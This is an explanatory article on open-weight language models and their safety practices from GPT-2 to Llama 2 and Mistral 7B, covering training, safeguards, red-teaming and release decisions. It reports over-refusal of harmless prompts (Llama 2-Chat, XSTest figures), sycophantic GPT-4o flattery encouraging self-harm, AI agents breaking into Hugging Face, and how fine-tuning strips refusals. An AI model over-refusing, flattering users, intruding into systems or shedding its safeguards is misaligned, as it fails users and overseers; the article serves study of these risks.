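# Open-weight language models and their safety practices, 2019 to 2026

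## What an open-weight release contains and where its safeguards sit

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights. *What are Weights?*, an explainer from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, defines these as the numerical parameters that set the strength of the connections between artificial neurons. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and change. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and users reach it through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests.

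Developers usually release open-weight models in families of successive versions and sizes under one name, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot AI's Kimi. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and released no other open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. By early 2026 the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts.

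Developers of both open-weight and hosted models commonly train them to decline harmful requests. After release, a company can keep adding protections around a model it hosts, but it has no control over the copies other people run from published weights.

### The files in a release

A release is a folder of files, usually on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. The weights take up nearly all of the space. A small configuration file records the architecture, such as the number of layers, so that software can load the weights correctly, and a tokenizer splits text into the pieces the model reads. The chat template turns a conversation into a single stream of text, with markers for where the instructions, the user's words and the model's reply begin. The template can affect safety because the developer trained the model to decline harmful requests in that format. Someone who runs the model with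 another template, or with none, may be using it in a way the developer never tested. A licence sets the terms of use, and a model card describes what the model is for, how the developer tested it and, sometimes, what data it was trained on.

Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, is a fairly typical open-weight release. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described it as a model with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time, released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The weights take up nearly two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, a common storage format. Willison found the model card much shorter than he expected from an American laboratory, and found almost nothing of interest in the document on training data.

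That last gap is the main difference between open weights and open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, notes that open weights typically come without the training code, the dataset or a full account of what the dataset contained. Its *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the software used to build the dataset and train the system, the resulting parameters and all the training data that the developer can legally share. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia and OLMo passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral did not. The organisation says these results are not certifications.

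The missing parts matter for safety work because someone who has only the weights can see that a model misbehaves, and can often reduce the behaviour with further training, but cannot trace it to the documents or training step that caused it.

### Three stages of training

Pretraining adjusts a network's weights to predict each next piece of text across trillions of words. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions like those that would follow it on a web page. It has not been trained to decline any request.

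The safety measure available to a developer at this stage is pretraining data filtering, which removes hazardous material from the text so that the model learns less of it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it helps to start this early because models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that knowledge is hard to remove later. One multi-stage filter from 2025 used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

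Casper and colleagues read the evidence as showing that filtering a whole scientific domain out of training data can leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge, while filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not have a lasting effect. One attempt on gpt-oss proved ineffective. They add that model cards seldom disclose how much data a developer removed, which makes it hard to say why some attempts work and others fail. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* hypothesizes that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific protocols and results that a model learns from particular documents and could not easily work out by reasoning. This would explain part of the pattern, since a model can presumably pick up toxicity almost anywhere. Even when filtering succeeds, a model can still answer questions about a subject it never learned if someone puts a textbook or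 paper into the prompt.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next and turns the base model into an instruction-tuned one. The developer collects example requests with good answers and trains the model to make similar answers more likely. For safety, the examples include harmful requests answered with refusals. They also need to include harmless requests that look harmful, with proper answers. Otherwise the model starts to over-refuse, for example by declining a question about killing a stalled computer process. Thinking Machines tested Inkling for both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests, using harmful prompts paired with benign look-alikes in 17 languages.

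In distillation, the example answers come from another model instead of from people. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5. A model trained this way may pick up some of the other model's refusals, and some of the gaps in them, along with the skills the developer wanted.

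The third stage, preference training, works from comparisons. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that reproduces their choices:

P(annotators prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A two-point lead thus corresponds to annotators preferring the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. If annotators consistently rank a refusal above a harmful answer, and a helpful answer above a needless refusal, the score reflects both preferences.

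Approval is an imperfect measure of good behaviour, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that flatter their users because flattery earned good ratings. It also describes adversarial training, in which developers construct attacks on their own model and train it to handle them. Nearly every leading developer uses this method to strengthen this stage of training, but attackers still succeed. Developers can train only against failures they have examples of, and one crowd-sourced effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models.

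Safety tuning is the part of these two later stages that deals with harmful requests. It changes what a model tends to say but leaves most of what it learned in pretraining intact, which is one reason further training can undo the tuning.

### Which safeguards come with a download

The safeguards described so far are model-level, meaning they are carried in the weights. Service-level safeguards are those that whoever hosts a model runs around it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can do none of these things for that copy.

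| Safeguard | Where it sits | What happens after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge left out by data filtering | Weights | Comes along, but a user can supply the missing material |
| Trained refusal | Weights | Comes along, but further training can remove it |
| Input and output filters, including guard models (separate classifiers) | Host's software | Works only if someone supplies it and the user keeps it switched on |
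| Usage monitoring and rate limits | Host's service | Stays behind |
| Identity checks and account bans | Host's service | Stays behind |
| Withdrawal or rollback of a version | Host's service | Stays behind |

Filters are the borderline case. Casper and colleagues consider them very valuable to publish alongside the weights, but also trivial for a user to disable. A small company building a homework helper wants the filter and will leave it running, but the people it was meant to stop will turn it off.

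Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can monitor and filter as thoroughly as any closed developer, so the two kinds of safeguard do not divide neatly between open and closed models. Inkling became available on Tinker, Thinking Machines' service for customising models, on the day its weights became public. The same weights therefore run with supervision in some places and without it in others. Closed models also have gaps, because some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and researchers have used that access to override its safety training.

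### Repairing one flaw in two settings

An outside tester might find that a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in a language that was rare in its training data. Such failures are well documented. The tester could report the problem under a policy like Thinking Machines' *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which explains how to submit a report and when the company will treat the research as authorised. If the model runs only on its developer's service, the repair goes roughly as follows.

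1. The company reproduces the failure and searches whatever logs it keeps for accounts that have already exploited it. It can suspend them.
2. It adds a stopgap outside the model, such as a filter on requests and answers in the affected language.
3. It trains a correction on the failed prompts, together with harmless requests in the same language so that the cure does not cause over-refusal.
4. It reruns its safety and capability tests.
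5. It puts the corrected model behind the same API. Users do nothing, and their next request goes to the new version.
6. If the new version turns out worse, the company restores the old one.

OpenAI took the last step with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the version introduced in April 2025 was excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version.

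Now suppose the developer had published the weights a year earlier, and thousands of copies are running elsewhere. Many are derivative models, which other people made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or distilling the original.

1. The developer reproduces the failure on its own copy. It has no logs from anyone else's, so it cannot tell how widely people have exploited the flaw.
2. It trains and tests a correction, publishes new weights and explains in the model card why users should switch.
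3. It updates its own hosted service, if it has one. This protects the users of that service and nobody else.
4. Each independent hosting company has to notice the new version, check that it runs properly and replace the old one.
5. Each organisation with a private copy has to do the same. For a model of Inkling's size that means fetching up to another two terabytes and retesting every product built on the old behaviour.
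6. The makers of derivatives have to repeat their own work on the new weights, or repair each derivative separately. Their users then have to update in turn.
7. Platforms can take down the flawed version, which leaves every copy already downloaded where it is.

The developer decides what it publishes and what it serves itself. Other safeguards depend on other people's willingness to act, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) see no guarantee that they will in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The document comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM family and makes this concession despite its interest in open release. They add that a large share of applications use a few base models, so an unrepaired flaw can cause many products to fail at once.

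Two further difficulties do not arise with hosted models. First, nobody has a complete list of the derivatives. Researchers can sometimes infer from a model's weights which other model it descends from, but only if they can obtain those weights. Second, the announcement in the second step may persuade responsible users to update, but it also reveals to everyone else what the old copies will do. A host can avoid this problem by fixing the model before explaining what was wrong.

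### Release cannot be undone, and outsiders can help

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back once people have downloaded them. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Casper and colleagues counted over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI cannot roll back those copies as it did with GPT-4o. Removing a model from the main platforms deters casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It does little to stop anyone who has saved a copy or knows where to find one. Tse and colleagues describe how one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result, which ordinary users can then run without needing the skill to modify it themselves. Because such copies cross borders, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models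 as a shared international problem.

The access that makes this possible also lets outsiders do safety work that an API does not allow. Thinking Machines, which has its own open models, argues that researchers know how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the guardrails on leading closed models had wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports this and also describes a July letter in which more than 70 companies argued that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make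 safeguards harder to develop.

The Hugging Face episode supports one of the companies' arguments, that defenders sometimes need a model nobody else can switch off or restrict. It provides little evidence about whether outside scrutiny makes the open models themselves safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that people are more likely to discover harmful flaws when more of them can look, and Tse and colleagues add that somebody must have the skill and coordination to act on what they find.

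Outsiders can repair an open-weight model, but only in their own copies. A company that serves speakers of the neglected language in the example above could fine-tune its copy as soon as it heard of the flaw, without asking the developer, whereas a customer of a closed service would have to wait. Without the training data and code, though, the company would be correcting the model's behavior and not the cause of the flaw. The repaired model would also be one more derivative, which other users would have to find, test and trust before it helped them.

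## 2019 to mid-2023: base models released with limits on access and little safety tuning

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as fake news articles, impersonations and spam. The company also withheld the dataset and training code, and released only a much smaller version for researchers.

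For the next four years, developers managed risk mostly by deciding who could have the weights and on what terms. They did little to change how the models responded to harmful requests.

### GPT-2's staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI replaced its refusal with a plan for staged release. It would publish the GPT-2 models from smallest to largest, with time between releases to study how people used each one. Meanwhile it shared the larger models privately with partners in AI and security research. Before each release it considered how easily people could get coherent text from a model of that size, how soon others were likely to build an equivalent, and whether anyone was already misusing the released models.

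| Step | Largest public version | Credibility score given by readers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters | None given |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a Cornell University survey of how believable people found each version's writing. In its final report, OpenAI treated the full model's small gain over the previous version as a reason to release it. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted it could not know about every threat.

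Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for each. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, short of the 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy that OpenAI had estimated in August a working detector would need. A detector that erred on 5% of genuine posts would wrongly flag 50,000 in every million.

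People disagreed from the start about whether these limits were necessary. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. It argued that comparisons with older tools such as Photoshop were flawed because faking had become so easy and people now relied so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release but did not say what OpenAI should have done.

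OpenAI had conceded in its first announcement that other researchers could reproduce the model. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI still released the last version, partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release. The example is a weak test of the method because withholding that version would have achieved little by then. It did not show whether a developer would stop if the evidence from a smaller model looked bad.

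The delay had some influence on other developers. Hugging Face decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report led by Stanford researchers, OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. The report also points out that early testers chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results, and it proposes that a neutral board choose them instead.

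### OPT-175B and BLOOM

OpenAI offered GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, only through an API, so outside researchers could not examine its weights. Meta built OPT-175B, a model of about the same size and ability, partly so that researchers could examine such a model. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (May 2022) announced its release under a noncommercial licence intended to prevent misuse. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply for the full model. Anyone could download the smaller versions, which Meta had trained on the same data.

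Meta screened every request for OPT-175B by hand and favored applicants with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan. Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) reported in July that more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for the model and that 668 entities in 49 countries had received access. Each successful applicant received a link to download the weights. This kind of screening is reasonably good at confirming that someone is a researcher, but it cannot establish how carefully that person will protect the weights.

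BLOOM came out in July 2022. Anyone could download it, but the licence restricted how they could use it. BigScience, an open collaboration, developed the model with computing time from a French public grant. Over 1,200 people registered for the project and hundreds contributed. *BLOOM* (2022) describes a model of 176 billion parameters, trained on 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. The participants jointly wrote the ethical charter that guided the project.

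BLOOM's licence is a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which restricts how the model may be used. BigScience presented it as a balance between open and responsible development, and applied it to derivative models as well as the original. *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, written by people who helped draft the licence, notes that these restrictions distinguish it from ordinary software licences. The copy of the licence in ScanCode LicenseDB links some of the restrictions to weaknesses described in the model card. For example, the licence forbids using BLOOM to give medical advice or to predict whether someone will commit a crime, because a fluent but unreliable answer could do serious damage in these tasks.

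Even supporters of open science found it hard to agree on such terms. When a BigScience member posting as yjernite invited comments on the licence in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a user promptly objected to the clause on disclosing that text is machine-generated. Enforcing the terms was harder, because BigScience could act against violators but could not see what people did with their copies of the model. Someone already willing to commit fraud is also unlikely to be deterred by a contract.

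### Harmful output that developers measured and left in place

The documents published with these models were frank about harmful output. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) gave OPT-175B the openings of 10,000 passages and measured how often its continuations were toxic, meaning insulting, hateful or threatening. Its toxicity rate was higher than that of GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. They concluded that the model was highly prone to produce toxic language and reinforce stereotypes, even after fairly innocuous prompts, and that prompts designed to provoke such output were very easy to find.

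Zhang and colleagues suspected the training data, which included a large amount of unmoderated discussion from Reddit. That material may also explain why OPT-175B was better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech. Both models did best when they saw a few worked examples first and could answer yes, no or neither. In that setting, OPT-175B scored 0.812 and GPT-3 scored 0.672, where 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues also suggested that safety controls in OpenAI's API might have affected GPT-3's answers. Because the test compared bare weights with a hosted service, it cannot separate the effect of the training data from that of the safety controls.

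Zhang and colleagues also had evidence that further training would reduce unsafe replies. On a set of conversations about unsafe topics, where a lower score means fewer unsafe replies, OPT-175B scored 0.567. BlenderBot 1, an older Meta chatbot fine-tuned on curated dialogue, scored 0.250. They recommended this kind of fine-tuning for anyone building a dialogue system, but chose not to apply any known remedies to OPT-175B because they aimed to replicate GPT-3. They called the technology premature for commercial deployment, and the model card ruled out real-world use.

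Releasing a base model without safety tuning made more sense in 2022 than it might seem to now. OPT-175B did not follow instructions well, and tended to respond to a direct request by writing a dialogue that began with the request instead of carrying it out. Developers would have had to train such a model to answer requests before they could train it to refuse them. OpenAI had shown how to do this with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback, only a few months before OPT appeared. Developers also worried mostly about spam, propaganda and prejudice produced in bulk, and it is hard to tell from a single request for a news article whether the person asking is a propagandist.

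BigScience also objected to filtering offensive text out of the training data. *BLOOM* cites a case in which a block list aimed at pornography also removed writing by LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. The project preferred to have fluent speakers choose sources for their own languages. This produced better-documented data but did not guarantee harmless output. The short form of BLOOM's model card reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023) describes the model as trained to continue text from a prompt. The full card warns that the model might generate hateful, violent or discriminatory language.

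Meta similarly avoided aggressive filtering of the pretraining data for its next model family, *Llama 2* (2023), and said the base models would therefore need further safety measures before deployment.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced the first LLaMA models on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. They were base models too. *LLaMA* (2023) reports tests for toxicity, bias and misinformation, and warns that these were not sufficient to understand the risks fully. The family stood out for how capable its small models were. The 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor, while OPT-175B had needed 16.

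Meta released LLaMA using the approach it had used for OPT. Researchers applied for access, and Meta approved them case by case and gave them the weights under a noncommercial licence. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan, and the files spread through peer-to-peer sharing. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted them, but it could not remove the copies on people's own machines.

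The leak of Stable Diffusion's weights in 2022 had been a warning. Stability AI had planned to offer the image generator as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which appeared in the same month as LLaMA.

Simple arithmetic suggests why this was likely to happen again. Suppose each recipient independently has a small chance *p* of leaking the files, whether on purpose or through carelessness. With *n* recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

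1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p*, the chance that any one recipient leaks the weights, is one in a thousand, then the chance of at least one leak is about 49% with 668 recipients, the number Meta had approved for OPT-175B by July 2022. With 4,500 recipients, it would be about 99%. Real recipients are not equally careful or independent, and more people want a copy of a more useful model. Still, a developer who wants many researchers to study a model has to trust all of them, because one leak is enough to make the weights public permanently.

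The licence still had some effect after the leak. Companies that wanted to avoid a dispute with Meta had reason not to build products on LLaMA, and academic groups that adapted it kept to the noncommercial terms. However, the people who respected those terms were the ones least likely to misuse the model. The leak showed that screening could fail within days, but it revealed little about how dangerous LLaMA was.

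### Alpaca and Vicuna learn refusals by imitation

Within weeks, academic groups had turned LLaMA into assistants. Researchers at Stanford released Alpaca on 13 March 2023. They started with 175 tasks written by people, had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 further instructions with answers, and fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the result. This cost less than $600. At the end of the month, a group led by researchers at Berkeley released Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online.

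Both projects were early examples of distillation, and neither group ran a separate stage of safety tuning. OpenAI had safety-tuned ChatGPT, though, and some of the effects carried over. Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's refusals of harmful requests, so Vicuna was trained to reproduce them along with the other answers. It also learned to introduce itself as an AI language model, as ChatGPT did.

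A model trained this way learns to imitate refusals without the preference training that produced them. Preference training can compare a refusal with a helpful answer to the same request, whereas Vicuna's data contained only the answers ChatGPT gave in conversations that users chose to share. Alpaca's data probably contained even fewer refusals, because most of its generated instructions were ordinary tasks such as summarising a text or suggesting a recipe. Little in either model's training would stop it from complying with a harmful request unlike any in its data.

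*TrustGPT*, published in June 2023, compared the toxicity of text written by eight models. Alpaca had the lowest toxicity, while Vicuna was among the highest, as was ChatGPT, the model Vicuna had learned from. These results suggest that imitating a carefully tuned assistant did not reliably make a model's output harmless. The toxicity test did not measure whether models refused dangerous requests, so it does not settle how much caution Vicuna had inherited.

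The Stanford group said that it had not designed adequate safety measures and that Alpaca was not ready for general use. It put a content filter on its public demonstration, then closed the demonstration within about a week, citing the cost and the filter's shortcomings. But by then it had published its training data and code, so anyone with a copy of LLaMA could train their own version of Alpaca.

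*Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, lists a version of LLaMA from April 2023 that the OpenAssistant project trained on conversations written by volunteers rather than on another model's output. Which requests it refused depended on what those volunteers thought an assistant should decline. By May, hobbyists were also publishing "uncensored" models without the refusals that other models had copied from ChatGPT.

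### From who has the weights to what the model does

By early summer 2023, some developers no longer restricted access. Anyone could download MPT-7B from MosaicML and Falcon-40B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and use them commercially under the Apache 2.0 licence. After the LLaMA leak, withholding models of similar ability would have protected very little.

In June 2023, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about LLaMA. They objected to the weak controls on its release and compared its answers with ChatGPT's. When asked to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote the note. Screening applicants for access would not have changed LLaMA's answer. Meta's next model family, released in July, included chat models trained to refuse such requests.

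## July 2023 to 2024: the first open families with published safety tuning

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each size came as a base model and as an instruction-tuned version called Llama 2-Chat. Meta had also trained 34-billion-parameter versions, but held them back because it had not had enough time to look for harmful behaviour in them.

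The *Llama 2* paper, released with the models, explains their safety tuning in unusual detail. Over the next year and a half, other developers released safety-tuned families. They faced the same difficulty as Meta, because training a model to refuse more harmful requests also tends to make it refuse more harmless ones. How well outsiders could judge the result depended on what each developer measured and published.

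### Safety examples and comparisons for Llama 2-Chat

Meta began with supervised fine-tuning. It asked annotators to write prompts that might draw an unsafe answer, along with the safe answer the model should give. The instructions covered crime, hateful or harmful behaviour such as discrimination and self-harm, and unqualified advice on medicine, money or law. They also described different styles of question, so that the examples would not all be blunt requests. Meta wanted each answer to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, and then give further information where possible.

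After a few thousand examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, and Meta switched entirely to preference training. Annotators now wrote a prompt, compared the model's answers, chose the safest and recorded whether the answers were safe. Only the chosen answer was safe in 18% of the pairs, both were safe in 47%, and neither was in 35%.

Meta excluded every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would also find the safer answer better. This rule is reasonable for a request to plan a robbery, but less obviously right for a medical question, where a very cautious answer may satisfy the guidelines and be of little use to the person asking.

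Each week, annotators compared answers from the latest version of the model, because a reward model becomes less accurate when the answers it scores no longer resemble its training data. In total, they made more than 1.4 million safety and helpfulness comparisons.

### Two reward models and a rule for choosing between them

Meta trained one reward model on helpfulness and another on safety. A single model would have had to pick the better answer and also detect whether the prompt was an attack, and Meta thought the tension between those tasks might make it less accurate. Both reward models started as copies of the chat model, so that they would share its knowledge and be less likely to give high scores to invented facts.

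The training built on the usual preference formula, but Meta added a margin *m*, which was larger when annotators had marked one answer as much better:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer) − m), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Training lowers this loss, and so pushes the two scores further apart when the difference between the answers is clear.

The safety model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of the safety pairs they considered clear-cut. Across all safety pairs, it agreed 64.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the helpfulness model, at 62.8%. The gap was wider on helpfulness pairs, where the helpfulness model agreed 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%.

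In the last stage of training, Meta needed one reward for each answer. For a prompt *p* and an answer *g*, it combined the safety score R_s and the helpfulness score R_h as follows:

R_c(g | p) = R_s(g | p), if *p* carries a safety tag or R_s(g | p) < 0.15

R_c(g | p) = R_h(g | p), otherwise

The tag marks prompts that might draw an unsafe answer. If an answer to an untagged prompt scores 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.10 for safety, its reward is 0.10. If the safety score were 0.20, the reward would be 0.9. High helpfulness therefore cannot make up for a very low safety score, but once an answer to an untagged prompt passes the threshold, a higher safety score does not increase the reward.

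The helpfulness score doesn't count on tagged prompts, so a careful, useful answer beats a refusal only if the safety model scores it higher. This probably encouraged some needless caution, although Meta partly countered it by mixing 10% helpfulness data into the safety model's training.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. Much of the detection therefore depended on the tags.

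Meta then rescaled the combined score and subtracted a penalty:

R(g | p) = R̃_c(g | p) − β D_KL(π ‖ π_0)

Here R̃_c is the rescaled score, and D_KL measures how far the model being trained, π, has moved from the model at the start of this stage, π_0. The constant β was 0.01 for the two smaller sizes and 0.005 for the larger ones. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd answers that the reward models mistakenly score highly but people would rate badly.

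Before this stage, the 70-billion-parameter model had generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta had fine-tuned models of every size on the highest-scoring answers. The smaller models therefore acquired some of their caution by distillation from the largest.

The paper illustrates the result with a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. An early version of the model wrote the email, but the final version refused and suggested ethical ways to communicate. The request resembles the one US senators had used a month earlier to criticise the first LLaMA.

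### Context distillation and red-teaming

Meta had noticed that its model gave safer answers when an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" came before the prompt. Context distillation trains this effect into the weights:

1. Put the instruction in front of an adversarial prompt and let the model answer.
2. Remove the instruction and pair the original prompt with the safer answer.
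3. Fine-tune the model on these pairs, so that it learns to answer safely without the instruction.

Instructions tailored to a type of risk worked better than general ones. In its template for misinformation, for example, Meta instructed the model to correct the false claim and then offer evidence. But the method could make a good answer vague and preachy, and it caused more false refusals on harmless prompts. Meta therefore used it only on adversarial prompts, and kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it above the old one.

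More than 350 people then tried to make the models produce unsafe responses, a practice known as red-teaming. They included Meta employees, contractors and outside specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Early on, they found that the model sometimes called a request inappropriate and then fulfilled it anyway. Meta used the testers' findings to train the models further and repeated the exercise over several months.

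Meta measured progress on Llama 2's safety by how many prompts that drew unsafe answers one tester could write in an hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45, which raised the average time needed to get an unsafe answer from about 33 minutes to over two hours. On average, each new version also resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked in the previous round. The hourly rate is better evidence because it covers new attacks as well as known ones. But a determined attacker can spend far more than two hours experimenting on a private copy of the model.

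### How human raters judged Llama 2-Chat

Meta next compared Llama 2-Chat with other models on 1,351 single prompts and 623 longer conversations, all adversarial. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a safety violation if most of them gave it a 1 or 2. Llama 2-Chat's violation rates were similar to or lower than those of the other models. ChatGPT and Falcon had the next lowest rates, followed by MPT and Vicuna.

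Falcon's result shows why violation rates should be read alongside a measure of helpfulness. Its rate of 3.88% was close to the 4.45% of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, but raters found Falcon much less useful. It tended to answer in a sentence or two, so its responses had little room for harmful or helpful content. It also did much worse in longer conversations.

The largest Llama 2-Chat model beat ChatGPT on 36% of about 4,000 ordinary prompts and tied on 31.5%, so it remained competitive after safety tuning, though the prompts did not include coding or reasoning. In an automated test, the share of toxic text fell from 24.6% for the 70-billion-parameter base model to 0.01% for the chat version.

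Meta warned that its content standards probably favoured Llama 2-Chat, because it had trained the model to meet them. It had red-teamed only the models' English answers, although some prompts were in other languages. About 90% of the pretraining data was English, and Meta described performance in other languages as fragile.

### Over-refusal, in Meta's tests and in XSTest

Meta acknowledged that its safety tuning sometimes made the model too cautious. To study this, it trained versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples and varied how many of its roughly 100,000 safety examples it added, from none to all. More safety data raised safety scores and left the average helpfulness score unchanged, but it also increased false refusals.

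False refusals stayed at around 0.05% on ordinary prompts, even when Meta trained on all its safety data. They were far more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

Outside researchers soon examined this weakness more systematically. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of ten kinds, each worded like an unsafe request. Some use a word with two meanings, as in buying a can of coke. Others ask about violence in a video game or the private details of a fictional character. The test also includes 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing safe ones as little as possible. For example, killing a Python process became killing a person, so a model that reacts only to the word "kill" will get one of the two wrong.

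Three of the researchers labelled the answers by hand, with two labels for each prompt. A partial refusal mixes refusal with compliance, for example by objecting to "killing time" and then suggesting ways to pass the time at an airport.

| Model and setting | Safe prompts: full refusal | Safe prompts: partial refusal | Unsafe prompts: full refusal | Unsafe prompts: full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
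| Llama 2-Chat 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 0.5% |

A system prompt is an instruction that whoever runs a model places before the conversation. Removing Meta's original system prompt cut full refusals of safe prompts by almost two-thirds, and the model still did not fully comply with any unsafe prompt. At least in this test, most of the extra caution added almost no safety. Meta stopped recommending the prompt after early results from Röttger and colleagues and other criticism.

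With that prompt, Llama 2-Chat responded that questions such as how to blow up a balloon were not meaningful. *Precision Knowledge Editing* (2024) reproduces a Llama 2 safety prompt that tells the model to explain why a question makes no sense instead of answering it incorrectly. The model may have been applying this instruction to harmless questions because they contained alarming words.

Removing the prompt fixed only some of the mistaken refusals. The model now explained how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft, but it still declined to help someone beat their partner at checkers. Röttger and colleagues attribute such mistakes to lexical overfitting, in which a model responds to particular words rather than the meaning of the whole sentence. If "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety tuning, the model would have had few examples from which to learn its harmless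 uses. This explanation is plausible, but they could not check it because Meta had not published the training data.

Meta's 0.05% and XSTest's 38% refusal rates can both be accurate. If one in 1,000 ordinary requests resembled an XSTest prompt, and the model refused 38% of those, such refusals would affect 0.038% of all requests. A programmer who regularly asks how to kill processes would encounter them much more often.

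XSTest is limited to short English questions without follow-ups, and small changes in wording sometimes reversed a model's answer. Its unsafe prompts serve mainly as a comparison, and a model that refuses all of them could still comply with a more elaborate attack. GPT-4's result suggests that a model can do fairly well on both the safe and the unsafe prompts, although GPT-4 was a hosted model and was stronger in general.

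### Mistral 7B leaves the guardrails to developers

The French start-up Mistral AI released Mistral 7B in September 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The company fine-tuned the instruction version on datasets publicly available on Hugging Face. It called this version a quick demonstration that the base model was easy to adapt, and said it had no moderation mechanism.

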